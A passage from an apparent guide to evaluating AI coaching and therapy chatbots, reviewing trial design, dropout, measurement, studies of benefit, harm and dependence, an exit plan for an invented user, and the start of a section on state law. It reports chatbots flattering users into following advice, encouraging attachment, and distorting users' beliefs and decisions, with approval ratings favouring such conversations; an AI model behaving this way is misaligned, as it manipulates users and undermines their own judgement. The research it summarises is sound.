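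PEACH's waiting list showed none of this, so the problem doesn't affect every trial equally. But a waiting list can't rule it out, because people on it know they haven't started yet and may put off feeling different until they do. *Can personality be deliberately changed?*, a preprint, shows how much this can matter. In its trial, 3,434 adults took an eight-week online training in a character strength they had picked, took a placebo programme, or waited. The training increased how much people showed the strength from moment to moment more than the placebo or waiting did. But for lasting traits, the placebo did about as well as the training. Both groups became more extraverted, more agreeable and less neurotic than the people who waited, and observers saw no difference between the groups in how far the targeted strengths had changed.

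If that trial had compared the training only with a waiting list, its designers could have credited the training with all those gains. An operator whose AI coach beats a waiting list may likewise have shown only that people benefit from a structured activity and some attention. That benefit is real, but an employer could probably buy it for much less.

### People who leave before the end

Only 552 of PEACH's 1,523 participants (36.2%) answered the questionnaire at the end of the coaching, and only 874 ever sent in a weekly report. The researchers had expected less attrition, because 67% of the participants in a similar six-week study had finished.

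Attrition can leave a trial's result uncertain. In an invented trial, 500 people get the example coach and 500 don't. Only 200 people in the coach group finish, and they gain 0.5 standard deviations on average. All 500 controls answer the final questionnaire, and they gain 0.1. The coach's effect then depends on what happened to the 300 people who left, whom nobody measured.

| What the 300 dropouts gained | Average gain of all 500 with the coach | Effect of the coach |
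|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 0.50 (finishers only) | 0.40 |
| 0.1, like the controls | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| −0.1 (they got slightly worse) | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Someone deciding whether to offer the coach to a whole workforce needs the average for everyone who starts, which is likely to be much lower than the 0.40 the operator will advertise.

The figure of 0.40 may also be wrong for the finishers. They may be more determined people who would have improved anyway. Suppose determined people would have gained 0.25 without the coach, and everyone else nothing. If two fifths of the controls are determined people, the controls' average gain is 0.1, as in the example. The coach then added 0.25 for the finishers rather than 0.40, and the rest of their gain came from their own determination.

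Dropout may also inflate PEACH's figures. If the people who left did not change, a gain of 0.52 among the 36.2% who stayed would amount to 0.19 across everyone who started. Olaru and colleagues found that those who stayed were also more conscientious from the outset, by 0.15 standard deviations in their own ratings and 0.29 in their friends' ratings. So the people who most need help getting organised are the most likely to drop out of both the coaching and the study.

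Some dropouts, like Ana, leave because they have what they came for, so an operator has to distinguish leaving the coach from leaving the study. It can pay people to answer the final questions whether or not they still use the coach, and phone a random sample of those who don't answer. If the operator reached even 60 of the 300 dropouts in the example this way, their average would be good evidence of which row of the table is right.

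### When the score changes and the person doesn't

Most of these figures come from questionnaires in which people rate statements such as "I am someone who is relaxed and handles stress well". These scores can rise for reasons other than the change the user wanted.

**Wishful answers.** Someone who has spent three months trying to become calmer would like to think it has worked, and may answer accordingly without meaning to deceive. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, tried to get around this by adding a measure that is harder for people to control. They gave 165 people eight weeks of in-person training in small groups. The first half dealt with stress and emotions, and the second with getting on with other people.

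Besides filling in questionnaires, participants took an Implicit Association Test. They sorted words as fast as they could into categories that paired "me" or "others" with traits such as "calm" or "talkative", or with the opposites of those traits. If someone sorts faster when "calm" is paired with "me" than when it is paired with "others", she has a stronger automatic association between herself and calmness. Küchler and colleagues call this association her implicit self-concept and what she says about herself her explicit self-concept.

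| Average before and after the training | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.86 → 3.22 | 2.85 → 3.28 |
| Emotional stability, implicit (−2 to 2) | 0.31 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.29 |
| Extraversion, questionnaire (1 to 5) | 3.21 → 3.44 | 3.21 → 3.37 |
| Extraversion, implicit (−2 to 2) | −0.22 → −0.04 | −0.20 → −0.10 |

Extraversion rose on both measures. Emotional stability rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation on the questionnaire but did not rise on the implicit test.

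Participants may only have thought they had become calmer, but people's considered view of themselves could also change before their automatic associations do. The implicit test was less reliable for emotional stability (0.70 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect) than for extraversion (0.89 to 0.95), so it was also worse at detecting change. And a person who handles stress better has gained something even if she is no quicker at pairing "me" with "calm". I would not advise an operator to use the test on individual users, but the disagreement between the two measures is a good reason not to trust a questionnaire alone.

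People's self-ratings can change because their standards have changed. In January, Ana gives herself four out of five for tidiness because she compares herself with her brother. By May the coach has shown her how organised people work, and she gives herself three, though her desk is tidier than ever. Her rating could also rise without any improvement if the coach persuaded her to call ordinary muddle "good progress". Olaru and colleagues mention a version of this problem, in which self-reflection exercises may give people more insight into themselves and so change how they understand the questions.

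Concrete questions help because the answer to "How many times last week did you hand something in late?" depends less on a person's changing standards than the answer to "Are you organised?" An assessor can also ask Ana in May to rate herself as she was in January. If she now gives her January self a two, then by her current standard she has risen from two to three, even though her original ratings fell from four to three. But she may remember January as worse than it was, which would make the coach look more effective, so this works better as a check than as the main result.

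**Change in a few answers only.** A trait score adds up many questions, and it can rise because a handful of them did. Olaru and colleagues tested for this in PEACH with a method called measurement invariance testing. In simplified form, it treats each part of a trait, such as the organisation part of conscientiousness, as

score on part *i* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ × trait + error

where *a*ᵢ is the part's starting level and *b*ᵢ is how strongly it reflects the trait. If the trait itself has risen, every part should rise in proportion to its *b*ᵢ while the *a*ᵢ stay put. The researchers fitted one model that held the *a*ᵢ constant over time and another that let them move. If the first fits clearly worse, the parts have changed in ways that a change in the trait can't explain.

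It did fit worse for all three traits they examined, most clearly for extraversion and conscientiousness. The 140 people who wanted to be more conscientious reported changes that show why.

| Part of conscientiousness | Change by the end of coaching | Change three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Organisation | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Responsibility | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |

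The modest rise in conscientiousness, an average of about 0.3 in the first column, came from people becoming more productive and organised. They became no more responsible overall, although they did rate themselves as steadier and more dependable, but not as more reliable or less careless. Ana, who wanted to stop forgetting what she had promised people, could have used PEACH and raised her conscientiousness score by becoming tidier, while still letting her colleagues down.

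The other traits also changed unevenly. People who wanted more extraversion became much more sociable (0.89) but not significantly more assertive or energetic. Most of this group were men, and most were single. Olaru and colleagues suggest that they may have joined to find a partner and worked on the part of the trait that would help. Among people who wanted less neuroticism, the score for depression fell because they felt more comfortable with themselves and more hopeful after a setback. Their answers to the questions about feeling sad or depressed hardly changed.

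Passing the test doesn't prove that the person has changed. If a user's standards for rating themselves shift by the same proportion on every question, the shift will appear in the model as a change in the trait.

Olaru and colleagues also looked at what friends and relatives said about each part, and found no significant change in any part of conscientiousness or neuroticism. In the main trial, however, observers did see increases. Much of the difference is probably due to sample size, because the trial pooled everyone who wanted more of any trait, whereas this analysis split them into small groups. The observers were also mostly very close to the participants, and may have attributed new behaviour to a good week. Some will never have seen the participant at work. For conscientiousness, Olaru and colleagues recommend asking co-workers instead.

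### A large effect from a small trial

Jaworski, Balconi and colleagues (2025) targeted only conscientiousness in a more recent trial, reported in *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*. They tested an app called Conscientiousness Coach on people with multiple sclerosis and on healthy people over 60. Users named their values, set specific goals for each, and tracked them in the app for 12 weeks. Of the 60 people who enrolled, 44 finished, 20 in the coaching group and 24 on a waiting list.

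The headline effect size is 0.93, far larger than PEACH's, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The coached group's average rose 4.3 points, from 40.2 to 44.5, and people's scores had a standard deviation of about 16, so the usual calculation gives an effect of roughly 0.26 standard deviations. The figure of 0.93 appears to come from dividing the rise by the standard deviation of people's changes, which is far smaller because most people changed by similar amounts. Both calculations are legitimate, but a buyer who reads 0.93 in a brochure should ask which one the operator used.

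The coached group did better than the waiting list on one questionnaire (p = 0.015), and the difference on the other narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). We can't attribute all of the difference to the app, because each user was also scheduled to spend at least six and a half hours with a human coach. Jaworski and colleagues intend to study whether AI can replace that coach.

The researchers also removed two people from the coached group during the trial, one because of a relapse of multiple sclerosis and one because of a major depressive episode. Both events met the trial's exclusion criteria, and nothing suggests that the coaching caused either. But if a coach made someone depressed, a rule like this would exclude that person from the results. An assessor should ask for results that include such people.

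### Measuring a habit

Operators of habit apps usually count repetitions, and Ana's planning score is also a count of repetitions. But a high count doesn't show that the behaviour has become a habit. Ana might write the next day's list every evening for two months only because the coach tells her to.

Psychologists measure automaticity, which is how far someone does something without having to think about it. In a common questionnaire, the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index, people rate how far they agree with four statements about one behaviour, such as that they do it without having to remember consciously and start before realising it. The method is quick and works for almost any routine, but it relies on people reporting something they are supposed to do without noticing. It is sensible to test the behaviour as well, for example by turning off an app's evening reminder to write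 a list and seeing whether the person still writes one over the next two weeks.

The best-known estimate of how long habits take comes from Phillippa Lally and colleagues at University College London. In a study published in 2010, they had 96 volunteers repeat a chosen behaviour in the same situation every day for 12 weeks, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch, and rate its automaticity as they went. Automaticity rose quickly at first and then levelled off. For a habit that starts from nothing, the curve is

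automaticity on day *t* = *M* × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

where *M* is the level at which it settles and *k* is how fast it gets there. The median time to reach 95% of *M* was 66 days. On that curve, someone is at about 61% after three weeks, the period that popular advice often gives, and at about 74% after 30 days.

A designer needs to know more than the median, because the time it takes to form a habit varies widely between people and between behaviours. Individual estimates ran from 18 to 254 days, and the longest are projections because the study lasted only 84 days. The curve fitted well for fewer than half of the volunteers. Ben Singh and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of health habits in 2024 and found medians of 59 to 66 days but means of 106 to 154, so a sizeable minority take much longer. In 2023 Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues analysed records of gym visits and of hand-washing by hospital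 staff, and estimated that a gym habit typically takes months to form and a hand-washing habit weeks.

An app that promises a new habit in 21 days is therefore promising too much for most people, and a one-month trial will end before most habits have formed. If the app sends reminders, the familiar situation that triggers the behaviour may be the reminder itself, so Ana's automaticity score could be high in April and her lists could still stop in May. Only a measurement taken after she has left the coach can show whether her habit lasts without the reminders.

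### A minimum design

An operator that wants to claim it changes people needs a trial with at least the following parts. Readers can use the same list to judge trials of language-model coaches and therapy chatbots.

| Part | In a trial of the example coach | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own goal as the main outcome | Share of promises kept, with the number made, for someone with Ana's goal | A better trait score that misses what she wanted |
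| An active comparison | A fixed programme of reminders and weekly questions, presented just as attractively | Expectation, attention and the passing of a bad spell |
| An observer or a measure of behaviour | Ratings from a colleague she chooses, or dates on which work arrived | Wishful answers and a shifted yardstick |
| Follow-up after use ends | The same measures three months after the coach is switched off | Changes that last only as long as the reminders |
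| A check for change nobody requested | A full personality questionnaire, and questions from each user's own list | Side effects that users like too much to report |

Users have different goals, so the trial has to measure their progress on a common scale. Before the coaching begins, each user can write down what no change, some progress and full success would look like. Later, someone who doesn't know which programme the person used can decide which description fits.

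The active comparison also makes observers' ratings more trustworthy. If everyone in the trial uses some programme, a colleague can't easily tell who has the coach, and so has no reason to rate one group more generously. The ratings should go only to the researchers. If her employer sees them too, Ana will choose the colleague who likes her best to rate her.

The main expense is the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs final measurements from about 390 people per group. If only 36% of people stayed to the end, as in PEACH, the operator would have to enrol nearly 1,100 per group, and the missing data from those who left could still bias the result. It is better value to spend money on reaching dropouts than on recruiting more people. An employer with a few hundred staff can't run such a trial alone, but several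 customers of one operator could run it together by randomly assigning who gets the coach first and who gets the reminders.

The check for unrequested change has to cover everyone, including people whose coaching had nothing to do with the trait being checked. In PEACH, Olaru and colleagues found that some parts of traits changed even in people who had not chosen to work on those traits. For example, people felt more comfortable with themselves whatever their goal. Few would complain about that, but the same process could make someone less spontaneous or less willing to help. The questionnaire used in PEACH divides the Big Five into 15 parts. An operator who tests each part at the usual 5% level has roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm, so a single shift is a reason to talk to users and look again in the next trial. None of the 15 parts covers what Ana does on Saturdays, so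 the operator also has to ask each person about the things they said must not change.

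## What trials and usage data show about benefit, harm and dependence

Few trials of current AI systems meet that minimum design. Most last only a few weeks, and many compare the system with a waiting list. But several have good comparison groups, and some measured harm as carefully as benefit. Together with studies of real conversations, these better trials give an assessor a fair idea of what to expect from a product like the example coach.

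### Coaching

An operator that adds a language model to a habit app should know what the model contributes. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this with an iPhone app for people who exercise little. Its chatbot, Beebo, asks users why they want to be more active, helps them plan each week, and reschedules workouts when something gets in the way. The app also sends notifications and shows a lock-screen garden that grows as users complete their plans.

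Twenty-six people used this version for four weeks in 2025. Another 28 used the same app without a language model, so they built their plans from a menu and received notifications based on templates. Everyone wore an Apple Watch, which had already recorded three months of their activity.

| | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People exercising at least 150 minutes a week, before → during | 31% → 74% | 41% → 71% |
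| Share of planned exercise completed | 87% | 83% |
| Belief that their current activity benefits their health (change on a five-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with how active they are (same scale) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Confidence that they can exercise regularly | No change | No change |
| Daily time in the app, first day → last day | 428 → 146 seconds | 126 → 12 seconds |

People in both groups took about 1,680 more steps a day on average than before. The watches showed no significant difference between the groups, and the rise in steps was, if anything, smaller with the language model. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference. It also had no group without an app, so some of the rise may be due to being paid to take part, answering weekly surveys, or the arrival of summer.

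Attitudes differed more, although Jörke and colleagues ran no significance tests on the survey answers. They argue that a better attitude to exercise often comes before lasting change, which is plausible but would take a longer trial to show. The question about health benefits also has a weakness, because a coach that lowers people's standards will make them more satisfied with how active they are. One user said that Beebo had taught them, correctly, that digging holes in the garden counted as exercise. But another complained that the chatbot was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan.

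Users in both groups mostly credited the weekly plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them on track. If they are right, the app's least expensive features helped them most. Yet people with the language model spent 5.6 times as long in the app as those without it, so an operator paid by usage would have judged that version clearly better.

Making a chatbot more empathetic may not change behaviour much. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared empathetic and unempathetic activity coaches, and people kept exercising with both. Their intention to follow the chatbot's suggestions rose slightly over time with the empathetic version and fell slightly with the unempathetic one, but neither change exceeded its margin of error.

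Comparisons with human coaches are more encouraging. In 2022 Nicky Terblanche and colleagues compared two ten-month trials of similar design, one using human coaches and the other a simple goal-setting chatbot. Both kinds of coaching outperformed their control groups, and by the end the chatbot's users had made about as much progress towards their goals as the people with human coaches. But people weren't randomly assigned to a human coach or the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed.

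A 2025 JAMA trial by Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues randomly assigned 368 adults at risk of diabetes to either a programme with human coaches or an app that used AI to personalise its prompts. After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met a target based on weight, exercise and blood sugar. More people started the app programme (93.4% against 82.7%), and more finished it. This is good evidence that software can replace a coach when the goal is measurable and the advice is well established. Ana's goal fits those conditions less well, because a coach has to find out why she keeps promising too much.

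### Therapy chatbots

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot is the Therabot study, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published in NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, then gave half of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other half on a waiting list. On a standard depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, depressed users improved by 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 for depressed people on the waiting list. The difference was about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for any treatment.

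As in any waiting-list trial, expectation and attention may explain part of that difference. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. So the result applies to a supervised chatbot, and an operator without such staff can't rely on it.

Pooled trials show much smaller benefits. In 2024 Wenjun Zhong and colleagues combined 18 randomised trials of therapy chatbots, with 3,477 participants, and found that the chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. Most of these chatbots were older and simpler than Therabot, which may explain part of the difference. Therabot's users were also more unwell than the participants in many trials, so they had more room to improve.

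*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested prevention rather than treatment, in a trial of the well-being app Flourish with students at several institutions. Its analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it. The app mainly increased positive feelings, such as calm. That benefit is worthwhile, but a buyer who wants to treat anxiety or depression needs trial evidence that an app reduces them.

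### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Operators often present it as a success when users act on a chatbot's suggestions. A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured separately whether people followed a chatbot's advice and whether they benefited from it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people, a representative UK sample, for one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies.

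Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received tips about hobbies. People followed advice on serious matters nearly as readily as advice on small ones. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% did what the model had suggested.

Their well-being did not improve as a result. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies (by 0.09 on the study's well-being scale), but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who ignored it, but this was also true in the hobby group, so the content of the personal advice probably wasn't the reason. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

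Every group in the trial had a conversation, so there was no group without one for comparison. The trial also covered only a single conversation with a model that is now old, so it can't show what months of coaching would do. But it shows that high uptake proves influence rather than benefit. If Ana's coach suggests turning down a project and she does so, the operator still has to find out whether she is better off. Flattery is a poor reason to follow advice, but in exploratory analyses, Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were more likely to follow the model's advice when it had flattered them.

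Letting the model use personal information raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved well-being at the follow-up, though only to the level of the hobby group. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that personalisation over five sessions changed neither people's confidence in their own abilities nor how much they liked the chatbot. An operator that wants to keep months of notes on Ana should therefore show that the notes help her, since the research so far gives little reason to assume they do.

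### How rarely trials look for harm

In a 2024 review, Jake Linardon and colleagues found 171 clinical trials of mental health apps, but only 55 reported on adverse events. Those that did often gave too little detail to judge the risk. In the trials with usable figures, 6.7% of app users got worse, but people in the control groups got worse about as often.

Similarly, in each group of the personal-advice trial, some 6% to 8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. Because the rates were similar whatever people had talked about, the topic of conversation doesn't seem to have been the cause. Without a comparison group, someone could have blamed the chatbot for all of these cases, or an operator could have dismissed them as ordinary life.

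Harms of this kind are very hard to detect in a small trial. If 7% of people get worse anyway and a coach raises that to 9%, a trial needs about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and Bloom had 26 users. Rare and serious harms are even harder to detect. If none of 100 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Luettgau and colleagues ran every message through a filter to catch harmful advice before participants saw it. The filter caught very little, but without it 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful message. The trial therefore measured the effects of talking to a filtered model. An operator that cites a trial should be able to show that its own product has the same protections.

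Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as harm. For the example coach, that should include worse sleep or mood, trouble with colleagues, and giving up other help because the coach seems to be enough. The operator should ask everyone about these harms, because people who haven't connected a problem with the coach won't use a button to report it.

### Attachment and dependence

Most concern about dependence centres on warm, friendly chatbots, and a large experiment tested the effects of this warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model to adjust its friendliness. At the high end it joked, claimed to have feelings, confided in the user and expressed interest in the relationship, while at the low end it was cold and formal. The researchers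 randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different settings, and each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People found the friendlier models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found them more helpful. Users of the friendlier models felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, friendliness had made no difference to users' emotional or social health.

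Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. They call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists also see in addiction. Friendlier models made it more common, with one additional case for every 23 people who used a friendly model instead of a cold one. When people also talked about emotional subjects, there was one additional case for every 11.

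These figures are changes in people's ratings over a month, which is far from a diagnosis of addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew the daily conversations were about to end, so it may partly be the ordinary sadness people feel when something enjoyable ends. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to give a coach a warm personality by default. Moderate friendliness produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

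Other randomised studies have found less. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. The assignments had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the changes over the month could have had nothing to do with chatbot use.

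*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A month later, the word games had become more of a habit than the companion had. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat continued use as proof of emotional dependence, since people can also form a habit of playing word games.

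A chatbot may also help its users less than an easily available alternative would. 404 Media reported on a study in which Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues had students text either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen person. Only texting a person had a significant effect on loneliness.

In studies that follow people for longer, the results can depend on the questionnaire. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When the researchers measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more. An operator that chose its measure after seeing the results could report whichever one suited it.

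### Conversations that distort the user's judgement

Trials follow people who agreed to take part, usually under supervision. To study ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could leave a user "situationally disempowered", meaning that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't truly hers, or acts against her own values. The last column below applies these three categories to the example coach.

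| What the conversation could distort | How it happens | What it could be for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms something false or claims a certainty it can't have | It agrees that her manager is clearly trying to push her out |
| Value judgements | The user leaves questions of right and wrong to the model | She asks whether she is a selfish colleague and accepts the answer |
| Actions | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to the model | It writes her refusal to a friend at work, and she sends it unchanged |

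One AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: the user treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, relying on it, and being in a vulnerable state. To protect privacy, the researchers mostly worked from AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test of agreement because the scale has only four levels.

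Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Coaches and therapy chatbots deal mostly with the first two subjects, so the overall average probably understates their risk.

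The rates are per conversation, but an assessor needs to know how many users are affected. If severe belief distortion were spread evenly across conversations, someone who had 250 a year would have about a 17% chance of at least one case. The cases are probably concentrated in fewer people, who each have several. Sharma and colleagues couldn't check this because they analysed each conversation separately.

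They also measured potential for harm more than harm itself. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Users in the second group had often sent a message Claude drafted, then expressed regret in comments like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

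In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. Conversations in which a user had actually adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Ratings fell below average only when users had acted, or judged something, in a way that wasn't true to their own values, perhaps because they had noticed and regretted it.

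This adds real-world evidence to the case against training on approval. The evidence is limited because people who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, an operator can't use high ratings to show that its coach leaves users' judgement intact. The operator would do better to adapt Sharma and colleagues' published rating instructions and apply them, with users' permission, to a sample of its own conversations. It could then follow the same users over several months, which the researchers were unable to do.

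### Taking the system away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied how AI assistants affect their users by removing access to them. The participants were 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

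People who went without the AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the other group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They saw more people in person, and the time they spent working didn't change significantly. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the other group, a difference that wasn't there when the block ended.

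The participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. More people dropped out of the one-day group, where the payment for staying away from AI was far smaller. Everyone had also said in advance that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users probably never enrolled. The effects are also small. But the result matters for a workplace coach because it doesn't involve companionship. If Ana asks her coach how long a report usually takes instead of asking the colleague at the next desk, nobody reading a log of the coach's replies would notice the missing conversation.

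An operator could run a similar trial on people who have finished their coaching. With everyone's agreement, it would switch the coach off for a random half, leave it on for the rest, and compare the groups after six weeks. Doctors use this design to find out whether patients still need a medicine. The operator should measure how well people do without the coach and how they feel about not having it.

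| Progress without the coach | Feelings about its absence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Holds up | Little distress | They have learned what they came for |
| Falls | Little distress | The coach works as an aid, like a calendar |
| Holds up | Marked distress | They are attached to a coach they no longer need |
| Falls | Marked distress | They depend on it, and should leave gradually |

Published trials rarely follow users after an app's support ends. Bloom's trial ended after four weeks. In Zhong's review, the benefits of therapy chatbots were no longer detectable three months after treatment, which could mean that gains fade when people stop or that untreated people catch up. Alberts recommends tracking users' behaviour after an app has reduced or removed its support. Until operators do this, their claims about lasting change remain mostly untested.

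To check more quickly whether a coach reduces its own role, an assessor can take users who are making good progress and compare how often the coach contacted them in their first and fourth months. A coach that is handing over the work should send fewer prompts and ask users to do more of the planning themselves. The drop in use among Bloom's users differs from this kind of handover because nothing suggests that the app was designed to cause it.

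Sometimes an operator shuts down an app that people still use. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting regulatory approval. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users, and some of them grieved as though someone had died. People who rely on a coach may have a more practical problem, because their routines, notes and reminders can suddenly disappear. Ana will lose the example coach if her employer cancels the contract or she changes jobs, even if the company that runs it stays in business.

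### Support that people keep

We judge glasses by how well people see while wearing them, not after taking them off. Someone may need glasses for life, and that doesn't mean her optician has done anything wrong. Many people likewise take medicines for years. If Ana is better organised with a coach, it seems unfair to insist that she learn to manage without one.

This objection is right about much coaching. Someone with ADHD may always plan better with prompts, and a rule that made everyone graduate from coaching would only hurt her. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. People who use GPS have forgotten how to navigate by the stars and are no worse off. In their view, a lost skill matters when the person needs it to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on them. Ana can safely let software remember that a report is due on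 Thursday, but she needs to be able to tell without the coach whether she has time to write it.

Glasses also have features that an AI coach may lack. They do the same thing every day, while an operator can change a coach overnight. Any optician can replace them. They don't make the wearer fonder of wearing them, and the optician earns nothing extra each time they are worn. Medicines are a closer comparison because some create a need for themselves. Sleeping pills can leave people sleeping worse when they stop, so doctors prescribe them for short periods and often reduce the dose gradually.

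Lasting support is therefore legitimate when the user has chosen it as support, it doesn't increase her need for it, and she could get it from somebody else. Someone with nothing to gain from her continued use should also review it with her from time to time. If an operator sells an AI coach as training and users get worse when they stop using it, the operator can't defend the coach as lasting support, because that isn't what it promised them.

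### Ana's stopping rules and exit plan

In her January record, Ana plans to stop at the end of April, or earlier if she comes to dread opening the coach. That is a good start, but dread is a late sign, and someone becoming too attached to a coach won't feel it. The operator should agree on fuller rules with her before she begins. The thresholds here are invented, and another user might reasonably choose different ones.

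| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| She keeps nine promises in ten for four weeks, without promising less | The coach starts handing over the work, even if April is months away |
| She has made no progress after eight weeks | She changes the method or stops |
| She asks the coach to decide things she used to decide herself | It asks for her own view first, and someone raises the change with her at the next review |
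| She talks to colleagues noticeably less than before | She takes two weeks off and compares |
| Something on her list of things that must not change begins to change | Coaching pauses until a person has discussed it with her |
| Her sleep or mood gets clearly worse | Coaching stops, and the operator offers her a person to talk to |

The coach can count promises, but as with the endorsement record, someone else should ask Ana about colleagues, sleep and mood, and keep her answers from her employer. A single bad week shouldn't trigger the last rule, so Ana and the operator need to agree in January how large a change counts and how long it has to last.

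The exit takes about a month. At the start of April, Ana writes her own weekly plan and the coach only comments on it. From the middle of the month, it only sends reminders. Before the end of the month, it gives her a file of her routines, outstanding promises and notes that an ordinary calendar can open. After that it sends no messages, not even an "I missed you" in May. The operator also commits to giving every user the same file and at least 90 days' notice if it closes the service or her employer ends the contract.

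Ana can use the file to set up her working-day reminders in her own calendar, where they are free and will remain if she changes jobs. The operator loses its monthly fee for her, which is a reason to put this step in the contract.

Suppose Ana kept 11 of 20 promises in January. In August, she keeps 18 of 20 with her calendar reminders on and 13 of 20 during two weeks with them off. Twenty promises are too few to be sure of much, but most of her gain seems to depend on the reminders. She chose them, controls them and isn't troubled by needing them, so she has no reason to give them up. But the operator shouldn't advertise that it taught her to remember.

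## Checking the system against law and professional codes

If the operator did advertise that its coach had taught Ana to remember, the Federal Trade Commission might act against it for making a deceptive claim. Most of the example coach's other faults are probably lawful. The rules for these products mainly concern what a company claims, whether it treats illness and whether it causes serious harm. Very few depend on whether the user agreed to be changed.

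### What the US states forbid

Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), which includes only laws whose official text he had read, leaves out Colorado and Maine and adds Utah, which allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* adds Idaho, which forbids chatbots to pass themselves off as mental health professionals. Because the lists differ, an operator can't rely on a headline count and needs a lawyer to read the current law in every state where it has users.

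| State | What a company may not do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
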